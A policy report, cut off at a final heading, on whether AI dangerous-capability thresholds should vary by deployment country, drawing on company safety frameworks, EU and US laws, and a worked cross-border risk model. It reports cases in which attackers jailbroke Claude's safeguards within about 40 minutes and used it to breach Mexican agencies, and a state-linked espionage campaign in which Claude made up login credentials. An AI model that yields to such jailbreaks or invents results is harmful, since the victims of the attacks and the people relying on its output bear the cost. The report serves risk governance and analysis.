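# Should dangerous-capability thresholds for AI depend on the country where a model is deployed?

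## What a dangerous-capability threshold is

A dangerous-capability threshold is a preset level of ability in an AI model at which the developer must add protections or hold the model back. Most thresholds concern hacking, AI systems acting on their own, or help with chemical and biological weapons, and some concern persuasion. Developers publish them in policies, here called safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

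Countries differ in how well they can withstand the harms in question, such as hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose language model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Suppose a developer offers a model of that strength in Britain and in a country with no national response team for cyber incidents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, according to a lecture by its chief executive that is covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. According to IT Pulse (2024), the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted 139 countries with a working response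 team in 2024. That leaves roughly fifty without one. The ITU also found shortages of skills, staff, equipment and money in many countries and in every region.

The same model would get the same score on any test of hacking skill in both countries. But British responders might contain a break-in to a hospital's computers in days, while it could go on for weeks in the second country, where nobody is responsible for stopping it.

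### The terms

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, and most later work relies on this distinction. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. For instance, a developer might decide that any model able to take over a company's network from start to finish must not go on general release without extra protection. Testers can check directly whether a model has this ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) measures hacking ability with a public test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

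A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity, regardless of which capability produces the harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not increase, by more than a stated number of percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

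Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, or restrict who may use it. None of these is perfect, and the risk that remains once they are in place is called residual risk. If a filter blocks most requests for malicious code but a patient attacker sometimes gets through, the residual risk includes the damage that attacker can be expected to do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in established safety engineering, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. AI developers largely make that decision themselves, although the people who bear the risk may live in a country where the developer has no office and no regulator.

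Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm, compared with what the person could do without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a hypothetical from the researcher Luca Righetti in which the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points when they have access to AI. Researchers try to measure such effects by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools. The measured uplift depends on what the model is compared with, and developers do not agree on the comparison. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic compared a new model, before safeguards were added, with what was possible in 2023, while Meta asked whether a new model enabled anything that existing tools, including rival models, did not.

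### From ability to harm

A model's abilities lead to injury only through a series of events, each of which can fail to happen. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the series into development of the capability, its diffusion to users, harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. When someone misuses an existing model that has a dangerous capability, they first get past its safeguards, perhaps with a jailbreak, an input that draws out help the model should refuse. They then attempt an attack. If no defence stops it, people are hurt, and how badly depends partly on how fast they can recover.

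If the Israeli security company Gambit Security is right, a campaign against Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 went through every link in the chain from an AI model's capability to harm. According to SC Media's summary, Claude identified 20 security flaws that the attackers used. Claude refused or resisted some requests, but the attackers got around its safeguards in about 40 minutes, according to the news site Live Science. They then sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 executed commands. Nine agencies' defences failed, and the attackers took about 195 million identity and tax records. Gambit expects recovery to take weeks to months. The account rests on one company's investigation, and Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach.

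Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier case in which attackers got Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an operation against roughly thirty organisations, but succeeded in only a small number of cases. Good defences probably explain some of the failures, but Claude's mistakes may also have contributed, since it made up login credentials.

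Murray and colleagues quote a formula for this chain from Wisakanto and others. The probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that the capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that harm follows if someone does. If any of these terms is very small, the product is small too. Capability tests help estimate the first term. The second depends on safeguards and on how many people want to do harm. The third depends heavily on the victim's defensive capacity, meaning the ability to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from the attack. Countries differ mainly in the second and third terms. Murray and colleagues therefore complain that safety frameworks set thresholds for model capabilities, which "are only the source of risk", but not for the risk itself.

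Bernardi and colleagues show that there are many ways to reduce harm at the later links without making the model less capable. In their example, a criminal has a model write personalised phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and let very few people open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is worth less.

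### Why developers measure ability

Companies say they base their thresholds on capabilities instead of risk for practical reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as a compromise between measuring training compute and measuring risk. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Risk is the right quantity but very hard to estimate, since AI has little accident history, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and interacts with society in ways that are difficult to model. The brief concedes that capability thresholds alone "may miss important contextual factors" about how people use a system after release.

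Koessler and colleagues also point out that no single party has all the information needed to set a threshold. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are, what they want, and where society is vulnerable. A developer in California that wanted to set a separate threshold for every country would need to know a great deal about each one's defences, and much of that is secret or has never been measured.

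They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. To connect the two kinds of threshold, companies need a risk model, which maps the routes from ability to harm and roughly estimates how likely each is. A capability threshold then expresses a risk threshold in a form that can be tested, but it does so accurately only as long as the assumptions about the later steps towards harm hold.

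Those assumptions are usually implicit. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting thresholds seemed to focus on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and give less attention to how likely that was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access or society may strengthen its defences. The same omission can make a threshold too lax where defences are weaker than the company assumed. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for hacking, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Hardening depends on the defender, so even a threshold written in terms of ability includes a judgement about defences. Protection that is reasonable for a London bank may be rare among provincial hospitals in other countries.

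Some of this context comes in later. The Frontier Model Forum's longer report describes two sequential thresholds. A model that crosses the first, an "enabling capability" threshold, could contribute to extreme harm if released without further protection. The second concerns whether the developer may release the model once safeguards are in place, which depends on the model's abilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and "societal resilience". The report doesn't specify which society's resilience counts, and it leaves much else to judgement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside reviewers ask OpenAI to explain in more detail why its chosen safeguards would be enough to keep residual risk within tolerance.

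### Which country, and what would vary

If a threshold depends on "the jurisdiction", it is unclear which country is meant. The user is in one country, which is the deploying country if the developer offers the model there. The victim may be in another, and the developer answers to regulators in a third. In the espionage case, Anthropic, an American developer, judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the targets were around the world. In the Mexican case, the victims were in Mexico, but the user's location is unclear. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports only that an unknown person wrote the prompts in Spanish, an official language in about twenty countries.

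Older industries rarely face this problem, because their accidents happen near the plant. The American nuclear regulator's threshold for individual risk covers people within one mile of a reactor, and its threshold for risk to society covers the population within fifty miles. Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can set a similar geographic limit for an AI model. Companies offer their services globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system, so the territory in scope "may need to be unrestricted". Spillover here means harm in one country that results from access given in another. When spillover is high, a country's weak defences are a poor guide to how much harm access there will cause, and a stricter rule for that country does not protect it from users abroad.

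It also matters whether the threshold, the safeguards or access to the model would change from country to country. In the example of Britain and the country without a response team, the threshold could be lower in the second country, so that a model counts as dangerous there at a level of hacking skill that would trigger nothing in Britain. Or the threshold could be the same in both countries, but once a model crossed it, the developer would monitor accounts more closely in the second country or block more kinds of request. Or the threshold and safeguards could both be the same, with the model open to the public in Britain but reserved for vetted security teams in the other country.

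People often treat a model's ability and access to it as one question, although the two call for different evidence and different mechanisms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing frameworks specify what developers must do as ability rises but include little about who may obtain the model. Access can change the risk considerably even when ability stays the same. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by a factor for the release conditions, which is below one for restricted access and possibly above one for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Access also affects defence. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz argues that the medium-term effect of hacking-capable models on cyber risk depends partly on who has the most advanced tools. A country denied access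 to such a model loses a means of finding its own security flaws.

Some industries already set risk thresholds according to vulnerability. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds where schools, hospitals or prisons are nearby. They also report that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion across industries and jurisdictions. That range reflects differences in risk tolerance, which could lead two countries with identical defences to want different thresholds. An argument for basing thresholds on national defences therefore has to hold even when countries tolerate the same level of risk.

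Suppose a model has the same abilities everywhere, and countries accept the same level of risk but differ in defensive capacity. Should the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt be the same in every country (a uniform threshold), or should it depend on the circumstances of the country where the model is deployed (a context-dependent threshold)? If it should be uniform, should the safeguards or the access still differ between countries?

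## What company frameworks and laws say about the place of deployment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set the same capability thresholds for every country. Their safety frameworks do consider some circumstances outside the model, such as who the users are and what rival models can already do. A country's defences could count as part of a few of these circumstances, mostly when the company later decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. A Chinese framework makes the deployment environment a separate part of its analysis. The European Union's AI Act refers to a territory, the Union market, but not to how well that territory can defend itself.

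### How the companies word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Both descriptions cover the attackers and the weapon, but not the health system of the place under attack. None of the four thresholds concerns hacking, although Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system.

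The policy's threshold for sabotage by AI systems does depend on context. It applies when people rely heavily on a model that has wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act on its own and deceive. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and later, perhaps, in governments. The same model could cross the threshold in a ministry that lets it manage confidential files but not in one that uses it only to correct spelling. So a threshold can depend on how a model is used and still be workable. But this threshold depends on use within a single organisation, and Anthropic can observe its own offices much more easily than it can measure a country's defences.

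OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one that its owners have strengthened against attack. OpenAI does not give a measure of hardening or name a country whose systems set the standard.

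Other parts of the framework also rest on unstated assumptions about defences. OpenAI justifies the High level by saying that such a model may upset the current balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. It treats this as one balance, although attacks are much easier in some countries than in others. OpenAI also tracks a risk only if the harm would be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Whether a remedy is feasible depends on who attempts it, but OpenAI applies this test to whole categories of risk, such as hacking, rather than country by country.

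Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google derives them by identifying the main routes to severe harm and then the minimum abilities a model would need to follow those routes. A model reaches the hacking level, however, by giving enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the victims' defences as well as on the model, so Google has to make assumptions about those defences when it applies the level. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to uplift in "reference scenarios", which presumably include such assumptions, but the framework does not describe the scenarios.

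Google discusses society's defences more openly when it recommends how well developers should protect a model's parameters from theft. For hacking, it recommends a moderate level of security, partly because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt if the model were stolen. Its reasoning for manipulation is similar, as it considers "social defenses" viable. For biological and similar weapons, it warns that some defences are hard to build. These judgements are about society in general. A country with few security engineers might not automate its defences in time, but the recommendation would be the same.

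### What counts when companies accept residual risk

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the companies look more closely at how they plan to release it. Google names several considerations for deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable:

- how well the safeguards work
- how likely misuse is and what its consequences would be
- the "scope of the deployment"
- what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them
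- how often related incidents have happened, and how severe they were

Google's example of scope is about size, in that a small private release may pose much less risk than a large public one. The heading could cover a release in a single country, which would be smaller than a worldwide one. National defences fit better under the consequences of misuse, since the same attack does more damage where recovery is slow. On incident history, Google writes that safeguards would have to be stronger if data suggest that people often try to misuse models at the level in question. A company could extend this reasoning to a country where attempts are unusually common, though Google does not do so.

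OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, considers the ways severe harm could arise in "the proposed deployment" and whether the safeguards are enough. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The phrase "the proposed deployment" is broad enough to include the country where the model is deployed. However, OpenAI's examples of deployment changes that call for a new assessment are letting users train the model further, releasing its parameters and adding significant features, and they do not include opening the service in a new country.

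Anthropic assesses all its publicly deployed models together in a Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. The report covers the risk that remains for each kind of threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also include anything else material to the analysis, which could include national defences. But because a report covers models rather than individual launches, nothing prompts Anthropic to consider whether a model that is acceptable in one country is also acceptable in another.

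All three companies consider what their competitors do. Google considers a release less likely to add risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must say so publicly, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

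The companies therefore already accept that the consequences of crossing a threshold can depend on the outside world. But competition mostly gives them a reason to relax safeguards, while weak national defences would be a reason to tighten them. A company that adjusts for competition but not for weak national defences will tend to underestimate the risk in poorly defended countries.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra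 found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both.

Since people all over the world use the same browsers, these results are relevant in every country. They don't show how much damage an attacker could do after breaking in, which depends more on local defences. OpenAI varied access to the model by user. It planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts it judged higher risk would face more refusals. *Path to Astra* does not mention the user's country as a factor.

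According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting its framework because models are approaching or reaching the critical levels it describes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the revision will better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". This could in principle refer to countries, but the environments discussed in the rest of the post are mostly OpenAI's own research computers and networks, which it has been isolating from the internet.

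### A Chinese framework that separates out the environment

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The framework analyses a threat by its deployment environment (the setting in which the model operates), threat source (whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself) and enabling capability (what the model must be able to do for the threat to succeed).

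Separating source, capability and environment makes the problem of unequal defences easy to describe. The source and capability can be the same in Britain and in the country without a response team, while the environment differs. An analyst who had to fill in all three parts would at least notice this.

The framework then sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark a risk that the developer should not tolerate. Below the yellow line, a developer may deploy the model routinely while continuing to monitor it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment more tightly. Beyond the red line, it should suspend deployment, development or both. Koessler and colleagues' distinction between capability and risk also applies here, because a line that depends on the environment is partly a limit on risk.

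The Chinese framework's idea of a deployment environment is broad enough to include national defences, but the framework does not set separate thresholds for separate countries. The February 2026 version of its accompanying technical report describes experiments on models and AI agents in hacking, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. These published experiments vary test conditions, such as how much computing power an agent has when it tries to copy itself, but do not yet account for a country's circumstances.

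### The European and American laws

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the Union market, through either their reach or their actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model's status is the same in all 27 member states, even though some have much stronger defences than others. The Act does take account of use within the Union, presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This threshold reflects how widely businesses can use the model, but not how well they could withstand an attack.

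Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under its principle of contextual assessment, they should consider three technical factors: the system built around a model, the software into which others may integrate it, and the computing resources available when it runs. An appendix on sources of systemic risk is more relevant to national defences, since it includes the balance between offence and defence, the number and motives of malicious actors, and the vulnerability of specific actors or groups. A developer could use these entries to argue that a model is more dangerous in a poorly defended country, but the Code does not require a separate assessment for each country.

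OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework uses one set of tiers for both jurisdictions. The tiers sort models by ability, and none refers to a language or a region. OpenAI promises to take "the model's release and distribution strategy" into account when it chooses safeguards. That strategy could include where it offers the model. OpenAI has not set detailed tiers for manipulation because it considers monitoring after release more useful there than testing beforehand.

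OpenAI's two documents cover very different scales of harm. The one written for regulators covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, close to the definition in California's law. The Preparedness Framework covers only disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Yet both documents describe the dangerous levels of hacking and biological weapons capability in almost the same words, including the phrase about reasonably hardened targets in the hacking description.

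This suggests that OpenAI did not calculate its capability thresholds from the harm figures. If it had, a hundredfold change in the harm would probably have changed the ability that triggers protection. So a government that persuaded OpenAI to use a lower harm figure for its country would not automatically get a stricter capability threshold. Someone would also have to work out which lesser abilities could cause the smaller harm there.

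Anthropic's policy does not use a figure to define "catastrophic risk". It applies the term to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Under this policy, a disaster that ruined only one small country might not count as catastrophic. Anthropic deals with California's definition in a separate document.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 referred to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

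### What a fixed sum means in a small economy

The $1 billion threshold in the American laws is about one thirty-thousandth of annual economic output in the United States, but a fifth of output in a country that produces $5 billion a year. If a cyberattack shut down that country's banks and port and caused $500 million in damage, the country would lose the equivalent of a tenth of its annual output. The same share of American output would be about $3 trillion, yet the damage would be only half the amount set in the American laws. OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is many times larger than the country's whole economy, so no economic loss confined to that country could reach it.

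Counting deaths raises a similar problem in a small population. An attack that killed 40 people in a country of 100,000 would kill the same share of the population as an attack that killed about 136,000 people in the United States, but it would fall below California's figure of more than 50 people.

A good reason to keep the number of deaths fixed is that it treats every life as equally important. If the figure were a share of the population, 50 deaths would count for much less in India than in Iceland. A fixed sum of money is harder to defend, because losing the same amount usually does more harm to people who have less. A regulator could keep the death figure and add a second test, such as damage above a certain share of national output.

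Such a test would adjust for the size of a country's economy but not for its defences. A small, rich country may have excellent cybersecurity, and a large one may have many unprotected hospitals. The harm figure determines how large a loss must be before the rule applies, while defences affect how likely an attack is to cause a loss of that size. Adjusting the figure is therefore a poor substitute for information about defences.

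The companies want governments to move towards common rules. Anthropic argues in its policy that countries should harmonise their governance, including their standards of evidence, "to avoid a race to the bottom". On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes good risk governance as "exportable". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" on the transparency and accountability of AI laboratories. Countries with common standards of evidence could still set different thresholds, because they could require the same tests and the same proof that safeguards work but disagree about how much residual risk to accept.

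### What experts thought about deployment context

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts what thresholds should be based on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The researchers invited 379 people, 268 from an AI expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. In all, 166 people took part, and 116 of them completed the survey. They rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could explain their answers. Other people could comment through a public consultation.

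The survey's participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose and metric. Possible metrics included deployment context, model capabilities, training compute, the probability and severity of harm, and a system's autonomy. Participants also agreed that not every threshold has to be based on the model. This supports using context somewhere in the set of thresholds, perhaps in a separate threshold for deployment, but it does not show that experts want a lower capability threshold for countries with weaker defences. The survey's list of key terms does not define deployment context, and some participants may have taken it to mean the setting, such as a hospital or a video game, rather than the country.

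Survey participants also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. Outsiders would have trouble verifying a threshold based on national defences, since governments keep many of their weaknesses secret. The questionnaire included international harmonisation, but Schuett and colleagues do not include it in their summary of what participants generally agreed on. They also warn that the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that its questions about compute and capabilities may have steered participants towards properties of the model.

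The table lists the contextual factors that each text names, and where a country's defences could enter.

| Text | Contextual factors named | Where national defences could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Reliance on the model and its access to sensitive assets; competitors' models and safeguards | "Other considerations" in Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Hardened targets; the proposed deployment; other developers' models | Ways that harm could arise in a deployment |
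| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Scope of deployment; other public models; past incidents | Likelihood and consequences of misuse |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Deployment environment; threat source | Deployment environment |
| EU AI Act | Impact on the Union market; reach | Effects on health, safety and security, for the Union as a whole |
| EU Code of Practice | System architecture; integrated software; computing resources; offence-defence balance; vulnerable groups | Offence-defence balance and vulnerable groups |
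| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Fixed numbers of casualties and sums of damage | Only through estimates of whether harm would reach the figure |

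## A worked calculation of when two countries need different thresholds

Safety frameworks and laws allow some consideration of a country's defences, but none specifies how far weak defences should lower a threshold. This report's own example, which uses invented numbers, compares two countries to show when weak defences should lower a threshold at all.

### The formula

Suppose a developer offers a model of capability c to users in country i. The expected yearly loss that results is:

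Rᵢ(c) = n(c) × Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ × vⱼ × Lⱼ)

Here n(c) is the number of attacks that users in country i attempt each year with the model's help. A share sᵢⱼ of these attempts targets country j. Each attempt there succeeds with probability vⱼ, and each success causes a loss of Lⱼ. Σⱼ adds up the product in brackets for every country, including i itself. The capability threshold for country i is the highest c that keeps Rᵢ(c) within a tolerated loss, T. Since T is a risk threshold, the formula is a very simple version of what Koessler and colleagues call a risk model.

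*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. The formula multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The results are global, so they don't separate well-defended countries from others.

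In the example, one attack attempt in ten succeeds in country A, which has strong defences (v = 0.1), and half succeed in country B, which has weak defences (v = 0.5). The number of attempts a year equals the model's capability, n(c) = c, so a model of capability 2 leads to two attempts. A successful attack costs 100 in either country, and the tolerated loss is also 100, in units such as millions of dollars.

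### Attacks that cross borders

If every attacker chooses a target in their own country, each unit of capability offered in A adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the expected loss, which reaches the limit of 100 at c = 10. In B, each unit adds 50, so the threshold is 2. B needs a threshold one-fifth of A's because attacks succeed five times as often in B.

Now suppose that a quarter of the attempts from each country go abroad. Each unit of capability offered in A adds (0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × 50) = 20. A's threshold falls to 5 because some of its users now attack B, even though A's own defences haven't changed. Each unit offered in B adds (0.75 × 50) + (0.25 × 10) = 40, and B's threshold rises slightly to 2.5 because some of its attackers now face A's defences.

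If attackers in both countries split their attempts evenly between A and B, where they live no longer matters. Each unit of capability adds 30, and both thresholds are 3.33. If every attacker picks the weaker country, each unit adds 50 and both thresholds are 2.

The table also gives the loss that each country suffers when the developer offers each of them a model exactly at its threshold.

| Where attackers aim | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Loss suffered in A | Loss suffered in B |
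|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at home | 10 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| A quarter abroad | 5 | 2.5 | 44 | 156 |
| Evenly at both countries | 3.33 | 3.33 | 33 | 167 |
| All at the weaker country | 2 | 2 | 0 | 200 |

Even a little spillover can change A's threshold substantially. If a tenth of attempts go abroad, A's threshold falls from 10 to about 7.1, while B's rises only to about 2.2. If more than half go abroad, A's threshold is lower than B's. With three-quarters abroad, A's threshold is 2.5 and B's is 5, so the well-defended country needs the stricter rule because most of its users' targets are in B. State espionage probably fits this pattern, since its targets are mostly foreign.

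In every row of the table, access in each country causes an expected loss of 100, so the developer has kept to its limit. But once attacks cross borders, B suffers more than 100, because the limit applies to the harm caused by access in each country rather than the harm each country suffers. If every attacker targets B and B's total loss must stay within 100, both thresholds have to fall from 2 to 1. With ten countries instead of two, and B still the weakest, they would have to fall to 0.2.

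The threshold also depends on who sets it. With a quarter of attempts going abroad, a government in A that counted only losses at home would set its threshold at 13.3 instead of 5. A's users would then cause losses of 100 in A and 167 in B.

Economists have studied the same conflict in environmental policy, where local rules can fit local conditions but tend to ignore pollution that drifts across the border. *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* simulates policies for American air pollution. When states act in their own interest, they lose about 31.5% of the benefits of an ideal policy, whereas a uniform national policy loses only 0.2%. This is partly because spillover between states matters more than the differences between them. But the result also depends on how the cost of cutting emissions rises as the cuts get deeper, so the percentages don't carry over to AI. And unlike a state,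 a single developer can set thresholds for many countries. If it set them separately but counted harm in every country, it would be closer to the ideal policy than to the self-interested states.

### Leakage and the benefit to defenders

Suppose again that all attackers attack only their own country, and that the developer offers a model of capability 10 only in A. If a fifth of B's would-be attackers still get access, perhaps through accounts registered in A, they make two attempts a year. Half of these succeed, and B loses 100, which is its limit. If a larger share get access, B's loss exceeds the limit even though the developer never offered the model there. If the model is open-weight, all of them have access and B loses 500.

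More generally, when the developer offers a model at A's threshold and withholds it from B, B stays within its limit only if the share that leaks is at most A's success rate divided by B's, here 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If B's defences were better, it could tolerate more leakage. So the countries with the weakest defences most need a ban and can tolerate the least leakage from it.

A ban also affects defenders. Suppose B's security teams use the model to find and repair flaws, and this cuts the success rate of attacks from 0.5 to 0.3. If attackers stay at home, B's threshold rises from 2 to 3.33. Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and multiply their probabilities. The teams could therefore achieve this reduction by making any one step 40% less likely to succeed.

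At capability 10, opening the model to everyone in B would cause a loss of 10 × 0.3 × 100 = 300. Under a ban, B's defenders would not have the model, and the loss would be 500 times the share of attackers who got it anyway. The ban is better if that share is below 0.6. But the developer could instead give the model only to vetted defenders in B. If a fifth of attackers still got it, B would lose 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 60, compared with 100 if the same share got it under a ban.

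But the defenders' gains may come late. Murray and colleagues left defenders' use of AI out of their estimates because they expect attackers to adopt it faster. If the developer raised B's threshold to 3.33 before the success rate fell, B would lose 167 a year until its defenders caught up.

Safeguards can partly replace a ban. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model, though they omitted this factor because jailbreaks still worked on leading models. If safeguards stopped four out of five attackers in B, the developer could offer a model of capability 10 there and B's loss would stay at 100. Both countries could then have the same model, but only with much stronger safeguards in B.

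### The weakest link

When every attacker picks the weaker country, the situation resembles what economists call a weakest-link public good. A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it. The amount available often depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, but for a weakest-link good it depends on the smallest one. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to a 1983 paper of the same name, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount available to everyone and xᵢ is what person i contributes. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city wall that protects the city only as well as its lowest point.

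In *Why cooperate?* (2007), Barrett applies the idea to countries, describing weakest links as global public goods that "depend on the states that contribute the least". Anomaly gives polio as an example in a 2009 review, also titled *Why Cooperate?*. The world cannot eradicate the disease while it persists in any one country, so every country has a reason to help the others become stable and capable enough to eliminate it.

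If attackers can reach any country and always choose the one with the weakest defences, that country's defences determine the threshold everywhere, even if the developer withholds the model from that country. Varian shows that weakest-link systems tend to become less reliable as they gain members with different costs, because the member with the highest cost determines the system's reliability. The internet connects nearly every country, so by this argument a uniform threshold for hacking would have to be very strict.

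However, the comparison with polio is only partly right, because polio can spread from the last infected country to any other, whereas in the example all the losses fall on B. A's reason to help B is that B's weakness limits which models A can have. If B cut the success rate of attacks against it from 0.5 to 0.3, the threshold would rise from 2 to 3.33 in both countries, even if every attacker still targeted B.

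*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) finds that one defender's good security reduces the risk that an attack will spread to the others, but also pushes the attacker towards their assets. Defenders who act separately tend to spend too much on security when targets are weakly connected, but a moderate number of them can spend far too little when targets are highly connected. So if A improves its defences, it may protect B from attacks that spread through shared systems, or it may send more attackers to B.

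In a weakest-link situation, countries should be less tempted to leave the work to others, because nobody else's effort can make up for a missing contribution. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least in this case, and most when only the largest contribution counts. But a country may be the weakest link because it is poor. The campaign to eradicate smallpox nearly failed for lack of money, although its benefits were hundreds of times its costs.

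### Testing the assumptions

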